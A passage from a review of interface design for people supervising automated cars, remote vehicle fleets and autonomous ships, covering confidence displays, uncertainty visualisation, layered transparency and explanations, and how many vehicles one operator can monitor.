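The difference in time to first input was not statistically significant, so the drivers with the heartbeat probably did better because they already knew what the traffic around them was doing. The eye-tracking data support this. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, the share of these drivers' attention that was on the road was 22 percentage points higher than in the 40 clear seconds before that, while the other group's hardly changed. The drivers with the heartbeat also gave more correct answers about the traffic when the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive.

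Before the takeover, the drivers with the display spent about 12% of their time looking at it, and they completed fewer searches on the tablet even in clear conditions. They rated their effort higher than the other group did and particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes.

The experiment also favoured the display because the car's only failure came while the heart rate was at its maximum. It is unclear how drivers would cope with a failure at 50 beats per minute. Someone who has learned to rely on the heartbeat might be looking at the tablet when the car fails without warning. The number beside the heart rose by one beat for roughly every 10 m of lost visibility, so a driver who reads "140" cannot tell from it how likely the car is to fail.

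### Why trust rose with the face and fell with the bars

One possible explanation is that people trust a machine more if it has human features. Kunze and colleagues expected the heartbeat to have this effect, but in clear conditions the drivers who had it trusted the car no more than the others. They suggest that only features people easily recognise as human, such as a face, raise trust. The results for the face, the bars and the heartbeat are consistent with this, but the experiments differed in much more than the symbol.

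An abstract display does not always lower trust. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that the bars may have lowered trust because drivers could not see what the system was uncertain about. But the face did not show this either, and trust rose with it. However, Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which both bars and percentages lowered trust.

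How often people see the display might also matter. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so drivers could take its absence as a good sign, while a row of bars may constantly remind them that the car can fail. The heartbeat is evidence against this, because it was always visible and did not lower trust in all conditions.

The explanation with the most direct support is that trust depends on the situation in which researchers measure it. Suppose a car can handle 99% of clear stretches of road but only 70% of foggy ones, and drivers without a confidence display trust it at 90% everywhere. A good display should raise their trust to 99% in clear weather and lower it to 70% in fog. Researchers would then conclude that the display raises trust if they measured it only in clear weather, or lowers it if they measured it only in fog.

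The ratings in Kunze and colleagues' experiment partly follow this pattern. Trust rose and fell with visibility in the group that saw the heartbeat but not in the other group, although both could see the fog. This does not prove that the same effect explains the difference between the face and the bars. To show that, researchers would need to compare trust in the same situations and with the same automation, changing only the symbol.

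Drivers can be right to trust a car less. The drivers in Helldin's study trusted the car less and took over faster, which is good if the automation was close to its limits, but would be bad if they also switched it off on clear roads where it drove well. An average trust score cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to compare trust with the automation's performance in each situation.

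### Drawing where other vehicles may go

Colley and colleagues (2023) tried to show uncertainty on the road by drawing the path that the car's software predicted for each vehicle. In their first study, 280 people in the United States each watched one two-minute online video of a simulated city ride. Twelve versions combined three shapes (a line, a double line and a widening cone) with or without a colour scale from blue to red, and with or without fading. A thirteenth version had no paths. The researchers left out blur, which had rated well in earlier work as a way to show uncertainty, because viewers might have taken it as a sign of immature technology.

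Trust, perceived safety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the versions, including the one without paths. Fading made people feel they understood the situation slightly less well. The plain line scored better on this than the double line, which one participant thought was easy to mistake for headlights.

This study's results are too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best. When the researchers discuss the study, they conclude that no design was clearly best, and they explain that they chose a coloured line because earlier work had used one.

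Viewers also could not use the colours in the simulated video to pick out a driver who was behaving unpredictably. Every path went from blue near the vehicle to red at the far end, because predictions become less certain further into the future.

The researchers' second study used nearly seven minutes of real footage and had 238 participants. A neural network predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds and gave each path a probability. Showing the automated car's own planned path increased trust, and showing the other vehicles' paths increased perceived safety.

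To avoid clutter, the researchers drew only the most probable of the six paths. This may be enough for a passenger, but it could mislead an operator. Suppose the network gives an oncoming car a 40% probability of going straight on and a 35% probability of turning across the automated car's path. The operator would see only the straight path. Drawing the most dangerous plausible path as well as the most probable one would be safer for an operator.

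### Three days with an imperfect overlay

These studies tested people in a single session, and trust may change as people get used to a display. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the United States watch eight-minute videos of real city driving online, every morning and evening for three days. One neural network coloured the vehicles, people and signs that it detected. Another placed icons above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross. The overlay had no confidence value, so viewers saw the uncertainty as missed objects, wrong colours and icons that kept changing.

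Average trust rose from 3.4 on the first day to 3.9 on the third, on a 1-to-5 scale. Perceived safety also rose, while mental workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly. But every participant saw the overlay, so the increases may have come from watching several uneventful rides. The researchers also added the overlay after filming, so its mistakes had no effect on how the car drove. Participants had good reason to trust the ride more each day, even though the detection software had not become more trustworthy.

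Half of the participants, 25 people, wrote comments. Ten described wrong or unstable markings, such as a statue marked as a person. Nine complained about clutter or flicker, and one of them reported headaches. The researchers had already filtered out some duplicate detections to reduce the flicker. Some participants wanted the pedestrian icons removed.

Removing the icons would make the display more pleasant but hide a weakness of the software. It would be better to smooth out changes that last only a fraction of a second and show a steady "unsure" icon when the prediction keeps switching. An operator needs to know that the car cannot tell whether a pedestrian will cross, but does not need to see every change in the network's output.

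### Displays that adjust themselves

*VLM-driven Risk-Adaptive HUD Interactions for Trust Calibration in Automated Driving* (Ren, Zheng and Colley, 2026) describes a head-up display controlled by a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text. The model judged how risky a scene was and adjusted the display to match. In the one-step version, it went directly from the scene to the display settings. In the two-step version, it first gave the scene an explicit risk label and then chose the settings. An online study with 22 people compared both versions with two displays that did not adapt. Participants reported more trust, more perceived safety and less cognitive load with the two-step version than with the one-step version.

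This is early evidence, from 22 participants, and higher trust counts as better calibration only if the risk labels were right. The two-step version has a practical advantage, because engineers can compare the labels with what happened next, as with any other risk forecast. If the model produces only a larger icon or a brighter line, engineers will find it much harder to tell whether the risk estimate was wrong or the display was poor.

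A display can also be adjusted to the person using it. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, tested this online with 74 people and a simulated car that participants could not control. Sixteen settings determined which overlays appeared and their size and transparency. In some groups, participants rated a design after a 33-second ride, and an algorithm used the ratings so far to choose the next design. They repeated this 10 or 15 times on the first day. Other participants started with a design they had made themselves or with the average of eight experts' designs. On the next two days, some participants kept their first design while the algorithm continued to adjust the display for the others.

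Among participants whose designs continued to be adjusted, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and cognitive load fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. Over the whole study, they rated the display's usefulness at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 among those whose design stayed the same. The 74 participants were split into 11 groups of about seven, so comparisons between individual design methods are weak. A small subset also answered questions about ownership, and those with continued adjustments felt more strongly that the design was theirs, which may have raised their other ratings.

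All of these outcomes are ratings. Colley and colleagues (2026) did not measure takeovers or test what participants had noticed, and they name both as future work. The choice of what to optimise is a more serious problem for an operator's display. An algorithm that maximises trust will favour settings that hide the car's mistakes if people give those settings higher ratings. The requests to remove the pedestrian icons in Jansen and colleagues' study suggest that some people would. It would be safer to optimise the match between an operator's trust and the car's performance. Measuring that match requires scenes where the car fails as well as scenes where it succeeds.

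### A confidence value beside advice

A confidence value beside a recommended course change should help a ship's supervisor accept good advice and reject bad advice, but this depends on how good the supervisor's own judgement is.

Suppose the software makes half of its recommendations with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and both figures are calibrated. A supervisor who always follows the advice is right 75% of the time. If the supervisor's unaided judgment is also right 75% of the time in both kinds of case, the best policy is to follow the 90% advice and use their own judgment instead of the 60% advice. That raises the success rate to (90 + 75) ÷ 2 = 82.5%.

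However, cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time in the low-confidence cases, the same policy gives (90 + 55) ÷ 2 = 72.5%, which is worse than always following the advice. The supervisor would have seen the low confidence value and rejected advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. Before adding a confidence value, the designer should find out how well operators do on their own when the software is unsure.

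### Choosing a display and recognising a bad one

For a driver who supervises the automation, the simulator studies support a simple confidence display with a few levels and a noticeable cue when confidence drops. Drivers should be able to read it without looking directly at it, since the heartbeat display took so much of their attention. Kunze's group later used a light strip and a vibrating seat so that drivers could keep their eyes on the road (described in Colley et al., 2023). The car's planned path is also worth showing, although the evidence comes from people watching videos as passengers. Sound is best kept for takeover requests and other moments when the driver must act.

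None of these experiments tested remote assistants or ship supervisors, so the display choices for them are based more on reasoning than on evidence. A remote assistant needs a mark on the doubtful detail, such as a school bus's stop arms, because a general confidence bar for the whole scene would not draw attention to it. A ship supervisor usually has time to read numbers with a margin of error. In the earlier example of two crossing ships, if the westward speed could be off by one knot either way, the display would show "0.9 (0.6–1.2)", which takes little more room than "0.9".

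Several faults show up in recordings or early trials:

- The colour or icon keeps changing while the scene stays the same.
- The display is amber for most of an ordinary shift, and operators stop looking at it.
- Operators cannot say whether a warning means "this is dangerous" or "the system is unsure".
- The objects that most need checking are the faintest on the screen.
- Operators look at the display so often that they miss events on the road or at sea.
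- Trust rises as much in situations where the automation fails as in those where it works.
- When the automation fails, the display often still shows low risk and high confidence.

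## Decide which reasons to show, how much and when

A red symbol shows an operator that the software rates a situation as dangerous, but not always which object is responsible or what the vehicle will do. Designers can add reasons, such as the object that triggered an action, the traffic rule the software applied or the outcome it predicts. Each reason takes up screen space and takes time to read, so designers have to rank the reasons, decide how many to show, and choose whether to show them before, during or after the vehicle acts.

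### Two ways to rank the reasons

Experiments most often use the ranking from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Level 1 covers the system's goals, intentions and proposed actions, Level 2 covers the reasoning behind them, and Level 3 covers the expected outcomes and their uncertainty. A display at one level usually also includes everything from the levels below it.

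Van de Merwe and colleagues based a layered display for ships on a four-stage model of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The first layer shows the decision, the second adds the analysis and the third adds the inputs. The layers follow the stages in reverse because a supervisor probably needs to know whether the ship will avoid a collision before learning how the software arrived at its plan.

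The table applies both rankings to a ship that is about to change course.

| Information | SAT model | Layers for ships |
|---|---|---|
| The planned turn | Level 1 | First layer |
| The other ship that makes the turn necessary | Level 2 | Second layer |
| The room available to manoeuvre | Level 2 | Second layer |
| The expected outcome and its uncertainty | Level 3 | No layer of its own |
| Every detected object and the state of the sensors | Depends on the designer | Third layer |

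The rankings put the plan before the reasoning, but they place forecasts differently. The SAT model puts forecasts last, although a supervisor deciding whether to accept a course change may need the forecast more than the reasoning. The ship display starts with the planned track, which is itself a forecast of the ship's own movements. The SAT model's advantage is that it includes uncertainty, which designers might otherwise leave out.

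Neither ranking suits a remote assistant who has to answer a question about the scene. In Austin, the most useful information for the operator was an input, the state of the school bus's lights and stop arms. Showing the car's provisional plan first could have biased the operator's answer. A sensible rule is to show the plan first when the operator is judging it, and the uncertain input first when the operator is helping the vehicle interpret what it has detected.

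### The radar screen, layer by layer

The content of the ship layers comes from an analysis of what navigators do to avoid collisions. The analysis in van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, included observations of and interviews with 11 navigators. Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate the layers with a radar screen showing the supervised ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on.

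In the first layer, a line shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three six-minute steps. At 12 knots, the ship covers 3.6 nautical miles in that time. The letters "GW" mean that the plan is to give way. Text on the left lists the current and next actions, including the speed. The supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and compare this with what they would have done. However, they cannot see whether the software has taken a third ship nearby into account.

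The second layer shows the reasons. The approaching ship appears in red because the software has classified it as being on a collision course, and another ship appears in orange because it will matter during the turn. Short labels give the type of conflict and the type of vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. A marking around the supervised ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes, and tables list details of the other ships and the factors the software used to set a safe speed. The position of the orange ship may explain to a supervisor why the supervised ship is not turning further.

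The third layer puts a green circle around every target the software has identified, adds a first classification of each, and shows the status of the sensors. Most of this is irrelevant to an ordinary turn, but only this layer lets a supervisor notice that something is missing. A radar echo without a green circle may be a boat the software has overlooked. The reasoning in the second layer could still look flawless, because the software can only reason about objects it has detected.

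To check the display, the researchers showed two licensed navigators five traffic situations and asked them to say aloud how they thought the system would solve each one. This is a good way to find confusing symbols, but it cannot show whether supervisors make better decisions with the display.

### What reasons do for supervisors

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews whether reasons help supervisors, drawing on 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. More than half were military, many of them about uncrewed aircraft, and only two were about cars. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve with transparency, and workload mostly did not rise, but the results depended on the participants' tasks.

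The clearest benefit was for people who accepted or rejected a system's proposals. They became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones in three of these experiments, and did not become worse in any. Their workload did not change. They answered faster in two experiments, slower in one and at about the same speed in another.

People who supervised automation and sometimes had to intervene also tended to benefit. For people who only watched, the effect was unclear, partly because researchers had little performance to measure. Designers should therefore be cautious about applying the findings to remote monitors, who mostly watch.

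Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, which improved in some and showed no effect in others. In one experiment, the result depended on the measure, with a benefit on SAGAT but none on SART. Workload rose in two experiments. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text participants had to read.

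A reason is probably most useful when it tells operators something they don't already know and need for their next decision. In one experiment, a robot reported what it saw and how it was turning, and in another version it added that it was turning to avoid a collision. The addition did not improve awareness, and most people could have guessed the purpose anyway. In another experiment, awareness improved and workload fell when an uncrewed aircraft reported which functions it could still perform and which ones the operator had to take over, information the operator could not have worked out from the aircraft's movements.

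Where the reasons appear on the screen matters too. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) describes three nuclear control room experiments, all with licensed operators, according to Van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two, the researchers displayed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled and added spoken messages. Operators responded faster, detected more faults and found the task less complex. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

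In the third experiment, the automation ran procedures across the whole plant and had its own separate displays. The benefits disappeared, and operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. They may have been watching the automation instead of the plant. The kind of automation changed along with the position of the displays, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. For a vehicle, drawing a reason on the camera image or the chart is still safer than putting it in a separate window.

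In another experiment in the review, airline pilots checked proposed landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. With more transparency, the pilots checked the proposals less. That saves time when a proposal is right, but a pilot who checks less may miss one that is wrong.

### Thirty-four navigators and sixteen situations

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) later tested the ship layers in a controlled experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. Thirty-four navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

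More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning behind them. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension, whatever the display. However, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 awareness, which is understanding what is going on.

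This is the most relevant evidence for a ship supervisor, because the participants were navigators and the task was about ships. The extra time would rarely matter to a supervisor with 20 minutes before the closest point of approach. It would matter if the software raised the alarm with one minute left, and the researchers advise caution in applying their results to time-critical uses. The task was to interpret what the system was doing, but a navigator who understands a bad plan faster or better still has to recognise that it is bad and intervene.

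### Two meta-analyses, two conclusions

Sargent and colleagues (2023) statistically combined the results of 81 studies on automation transparency. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), this meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed. People also relied on the automation more and had better situation awareness.

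Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. She found 46 eligible experiments, all randomised, and grouped them by how many types of information the more transparent version added. One such comparison, reported in her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

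Much of the disagreement probably comes from which experiments the researchers combined. Sargent and colleagues counted several kinds of information as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how the algorithm worked. The average effect across all of these can be positive even if adding one of them has no reliable effect. An analysis of only ten studies also has a wide margin of error, so it can fail to show a clear benefit even if one exists. Journals tend to publish positive results, which could make transparency look more beneficial in either analysis than it really is. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the risk of this publication bias.

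A designer also needs to know how much the effect varies from one system to the next. Suppose the average benefit is 0.4 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.15, and the true effects in different systems have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then almost certainly positive, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.7. But the range for a new system is roughly

0.4 ± 2 × √(0.15² + 0.5²) = −0.6 to 1.4

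With these invented figures, transparency helps on average but could still make the designer's own system worse. More experiments would narrow the range for the average effect but do little to narrow the range for a single system, which mostly reflects real differences between systems. Rajabiyazdi concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a universal principle, so the designer still has to test each display with its own operators.

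### Reasons and confidence values

Some experiments presented reasons and confidence together, so no one could tell which had helped. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment that varied them separately. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

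For half the missions, the students saw only how the adviser had weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each of these, how it had calculated the scores, and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. About half the students also saw with each recommendation whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90% and 60%.

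The fuller reasons made decisions more accurate and faster, reduced workload and increased trust. The confidence values had no overall effect on any of these measures, although the students did use them. When the adviser was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more recommendations, both wrong and right, and took longer to decide.

At 60% confidence, the advice was still right more often than wrong, so rejecting it without a better reason was usually a mistake. The outcome can differ when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. The 2024 paper contrasts its results with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, who gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft. When that system reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite was a good strategy. The confidence values helped those pilots avoid following wrong advice.

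The reasons helped the students accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. Suppose an adviser is right in 75 of 100 cases. Without reasons, an operator accepts 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With reasons, the operator accepts 66 of the right recommendations and still rejects 15 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 81, but the operator follows wrong advice 10 times in both cases. If those 10 errors cause collisions and rejecting right advice causes only delays, showing reasons improves efficiency but not safety.

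Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* when they combined six of their group's experiments with this task. Fuller reasons increased accuracy, speed and trust, and lowered workload. Accuracy improved because participants accepted correct advice more often, and they also became more inclined to agree with the system in general.

The reasons did contain the clues needed to reject wrong advice. When the adviser had overlooked a relevant condition, that condition's symbol was missing from the graph. But participants could notice this only by comparing the graph with the map, because a graph based on incomplete data looks as tidy as any other. A better display would make the comparison for them, for example by listing the conditions on the map and marking any the system had not included. A vehicle can do this only if it has a second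 source to compare with, such as a radar echo that matches nothing its camera software has detected.

Operators may also stop checking if the system is usually right. The 2024 paper cites an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which fuller reasons helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable adviser but did not stop them from following wrong advice from a more reliable one. As in Endsley's automation conundrum, operators may not read the reasons for a rare error even when they are on the screen.

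### A ship that breaks the usual rule

Pharmer and colleagues tested a different way to give reasons, by explaining the system's priorities before the task began. In a simplified ship simulation, 72 psychology students chose which way to turn to avoid another vessel. They had learned that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other. An automated aid sometimes recommended turning left because that was safer or more efficient. In an earlier version of the experiment, many students had refused to follow that recommendation.

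For the new version, the researchers made the aid take the rules of the road into account, along with safety and efficiency, and told the students so. Students followed 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left. The researchers compare this with 48% in the earlier experiment and conclude that the explanation helped. But elsewhere the paper gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean no increase. The figures also come from separate experiments, and the new aid had a different algorithm as well as a different explanation. Explaining the priorities in advance is still sensible, because a supervisor who sees a ship break a rule will want to know whether the software took that rule into account.

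In a second experiment with another 56 students, half saw a confidence value with each recommendation. Seeing the value made no significant difference to how often the students followed the aid or how far apart the ships passed.

| Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The aid was never wrong in the easiest cases and wrong about 40% of the time in the hardest, but the confidence shown differed by at most 15 percentage points. A student had little reason to treat 68% very differently from 76%. Across both groups, students also followed the aid less often in the hard cases (64% of the time) than in the easy ones (81%). They may have noticed for themselves that some cases were difficult. These results are weak evidence about well-calibrated confidence values that give operators information they cannot already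 see.

### Show the reasons or wait until the operator asks

Some designers avoid clutter by hiding the reasons until the operator requests them. Tatasciore and colleagues expected another benefit, because people who choose to see information may read it more carefully. In two experiments with 73 and 88 participants, they compared brief reasons, fuller reasons, and a version that let participants choose between the two for each mission.

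Participants chose the fuller reasons for only about 41% of missions, even though the reasons appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never chose them and 14% always did. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed version did.

People chose the fuller reasons more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This is a serious problem for an operator's display because a remote assistant might not ask for more information about a case that looks easy, even if a mistake could injure someone. It would be safer for the software to show the key reason automatically whenever the possible harm is high, and let the operator open the rest.

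Reasons may also work poorly without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the extra information separately. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people seemed to examine it more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation. The result supports putting the plan first when an operator is judging a plan, so that the reasons have something definite to support or contradict.

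### Explanations for people in the car

Studies of cars have looked more closely at wording and timing, but most of their participants were effectively passengers. An exception is *Why did my car just do that?* by Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in which 64 people drove a simulated car that could brake by itself. Before it braked, some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and others heard nothing.

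In one study, drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly, while those who heard only why drove better and liked the message more. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. A driver can already feel a car brake, so saying what the car is doing adds little, while saying why directs attention to the road. Because drivers did not like the safest version best, choosing a message by popularity could lead to less safe driving.

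*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) studied the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people sat in a simulated automated car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. In a fourth version, they could approve or reject the action after hearing the explanation. Participants trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and workload did not differ. They had a decision to make only in the version with approval, so the study cannot establish whether an early explanation helps a driver intervene.

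In *Investigating explanations in conditional and highly automated driving* (2022), Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou showed 340 people online explanations written for each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Trust was highest when the explanation helped people understand the situation (level 2), but they also reported more workload at that level. Participants were more satisfied with purely visual explanations at levels 1 and 2, and with pictures and speech combined at level 3. They watched driving scenes and could not control the car.

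More detail can also change whether people want to take control. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford tested spoken explanations with 39 passengers in a driving simulator (*Effects of explanation specificity on passengers in autonomous driving*, 2023). An abstract explanation might mention an obstacle, while a specific one might mention a cyclist crossing from the left. Both kinds had similar benefits for perceived safety and anxiety, but only the specific ones affected the passengers' desire to take over the driving. For a driver who can take over, the added detail could help them notice that the car has misidentified the cyclist, but it could also prompt an unnecessary takeover that creates a new danger.

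### When the explanation is wrong

A car can drive correctly and still give the wrong reason. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people judged simulated rides as passengers. Errors in the explanations made them less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanations and more likely to want control. They also rated the car's driving ability lower, although it drove identically. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation could cause more harm.

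Whether a wrong explanation should lower an operator's trust in the driving depends on how the software produces its explanations. If they come directly from the data that the car uses to plan, a car that displays "stopping for a pedestrian" beside an empty pavement has detected a pedestrian who isn't there, and the operator has good reason to trust the driving less. But if a separate language model writes the explanation from the camera images, the mistake may be in the explanation alone, and the car may have stopped for a good reason. Operators cannot tell these cases apart unless the designer has told them where the explanations come from.

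A separate explanation system can also make the opposite mistake and give a convincing reason for a bad decision. Nobody is likely to complain about that, so it may be harder to find in testing. Engineers can reduce both errors by checking each explanation against the planning data before displaying it, and showing only the planned action if the two disagree.

Drivers could notice even a low error rate. If a car explains 100 actions an hour and 2% of the explanations are wrong, the driver gets two wrong explanations an hour. Explaining only unusual actions would reduce this number and give the driver less to read.

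### When seconds count

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles as in the 2024 experiment, but had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Fuller reasons made their decisions more accurate, but did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by the shorter time. Together with the navigators' slower comprehension, this suggests that designers should not rely on explanations to make up for giving operators too little time.

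A rough calculation helps to decide what will fit:

Time for reading = time available − time to look at the scene − time to act

In the simulator experiment with the heartbeat display, drivers had seven seconds to avoid a stopped vehicle. If a driver needs three seconds to look at the traffic and two to steer, two seconds remain for reading. At four words a second, the driver can read eight words in that time, assuming they start immediately and understand the message the first time. "Stopped vehicle ahead, car passing on right" is seven words. Explaining which paths the software rejected would use up the time the driver needs to steer.

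When the operator has only seconds to act, the display should therefore show the decision and give the reasons before or afterwards. The study by Koo and colleagues suggests one exception, since drivers did badly when they heard only what the car was doing. The display should also show the object that caused the decision, as a symbol at the right place on the windscreen or in two or three words. No experiment described here has tested this whole rule, and it needs testing with each kind of operator.

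| Operator | During the decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who supervises | Planned action and the object behind it | Situations the car handles badly | Short reason for an unexpected action |
| Driver who takes over | Takeover request and position of the danger | Signs that a request may be coming | Why the car could not continue |
| Remote assistant | The question and the doubtful detail | What the car can and cannot check itself | Result of the answer |
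| Ship supervisor, with minutes available | Plan, then the ships that affect it, with inputs on request | Priorities of the software | Record of rejected plans |

Giving reasons beforehand works best for things that change slowly, such as fog or the software's priorities. Reasons given afterwards can improve only later decisions. They also suit the German technical supervisor's investigation of an emergency stop, because the vehicle is already stationary and the supervisor usually has time to read the full explanation and compare it with the sensor data.

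## Support one operator who watches many vehicles

An operator responsible for several vehicles has to decide which one to look at before any display or explanation can help. A driver who supervises one car may notice a hazard late, but doesn't have to choose which car to watch. A remote operator may be watching one car wait for its passengers while another has been stopped at a green light for a minute.

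Checking the vehicles in turn works only for small fleets. An operator who looks at each vehicle for two seconds sees each one every 10 seconds in a fleet of five, but only every 80 seconds in a fleet of 40. A stop is also a poor sign of trouble, because most stopped vehicles start again on their own when the lights change or the traffic clears. The interface therefore has to pick out the few vehicles that need the operator and show why the others can wait.

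### Three, five, seven and nine vehicles

Researchers have estimated that one person can supervise between two and 12 automated vehicles or robots. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of this spread to studies that combined watching vehicles with helping them, since the help took much longer in some studies than in others. They tested only the watching. Their 24 participants monitored simulated cars driving around Coventry, England, and handed any car that seemed to need help to an imaginary second operator. Each participant watched groups of three, five, seven and nine cars, for 15 minutes per group.

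Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, describe the interface. One large screen showed the view from the front of every car, with three further cues:

- A coloured border. The instructions defined green as "not stopped", amber as stopped but probably only for a while, and red as possibly stopped for good.
- A timer that showed how long the car had been standing still.
- A text message with the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped In Congestion", which also told the participant if the car might need assistance or definitely did.

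The border turned amber once a car had stood still for 10 seconds, which happened in about 68% of stops. The average stop lasted about 20 seconds. The study also included longer stops, averaging 51 seconds, meant to prompt an intervention. During these stops, the car asked for help, stayed put after the lights had changed, could not get through a blocked junction, or stopped for no apparent reason. Each car had a longer stop about every 10 minutes, so a participant with nine cars faced one roughly every 67 seconds.

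Participants had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that did not need help. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) puts the safe limit at five cars and reports an average response time of 13 seconds.

The university says performance "dropped considerably" with nine cars, but the journal abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges of up to nine without significant degradation. Both could be true, because a clear drop in the average can fail to reach statistical significance when only 24 people take part and their scores vary widely. Five cars is a cautious limit for steady work, and it is still unproven that one operator can handle nine.

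The limit may not hold for a working control room. The participants were experienced drivers with little monitoring experience, and 15 minutes is too short to show how attention fades over a shift. Problems were also frequent, which probably kept people alert, but participants did not have to solve them. If each problem had taken half a minute to solve, a person with nine cars would have had to neglect the other eight for almost half the time.

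### When the amber border failed to appear

In each of the four trials, the researchers left one car's border green during its last stop, although the car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds. For each participant, two of these stops called for an intervention and two did not. Participants intervened more often without the amber border, both when the car needed help and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

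Bogg and Birrell suggest that a stationary car bothers people the way an unfinished task does, and that acting feels more responsible than waiting. They think the amber border counters the urge to act by showing that the system has detected the stop, so the operator can safely do nothing.

This is plausible, but the result has a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that green meant "not stopped", so a stopped car with a green border looked faulty, and calling for help was sensible. An interface that never had an amber border would not give that impression. To find out whether the alert reduces interventions, researchers would need a group that never sees or hears about it. The changed stop was also always the car's last, so its position in the trial could have affected the result.

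The amber alert may have reassured people, but they also intervened less with it when the car needed help. It seems to have made them less willing to intervene without making them better at telling whether a stopped car needed help. The instructions may have caused this, since they defined amber as a stop that would probably end by itself. A designer who wants amber to prompt operators to check a car should not define it that way.

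Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. In a large fleet, silence would be riskier than an explicit "unsure" message, because the operator could easily overlook a missing message among dozens of vehicles and could not tell an unsure vehicle from one with a broken data connection.

### Duration and the vehicle's own message

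The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a strong correlation, r = 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Bogg and Birrell interpret this as a sign of growing tension, but a longer stop also gives people more time to act. Someone with a constant 1% chance of intervening each second would intervene in 18% of 20-second stops and 39% of 50-second stops, without growing any more tense.

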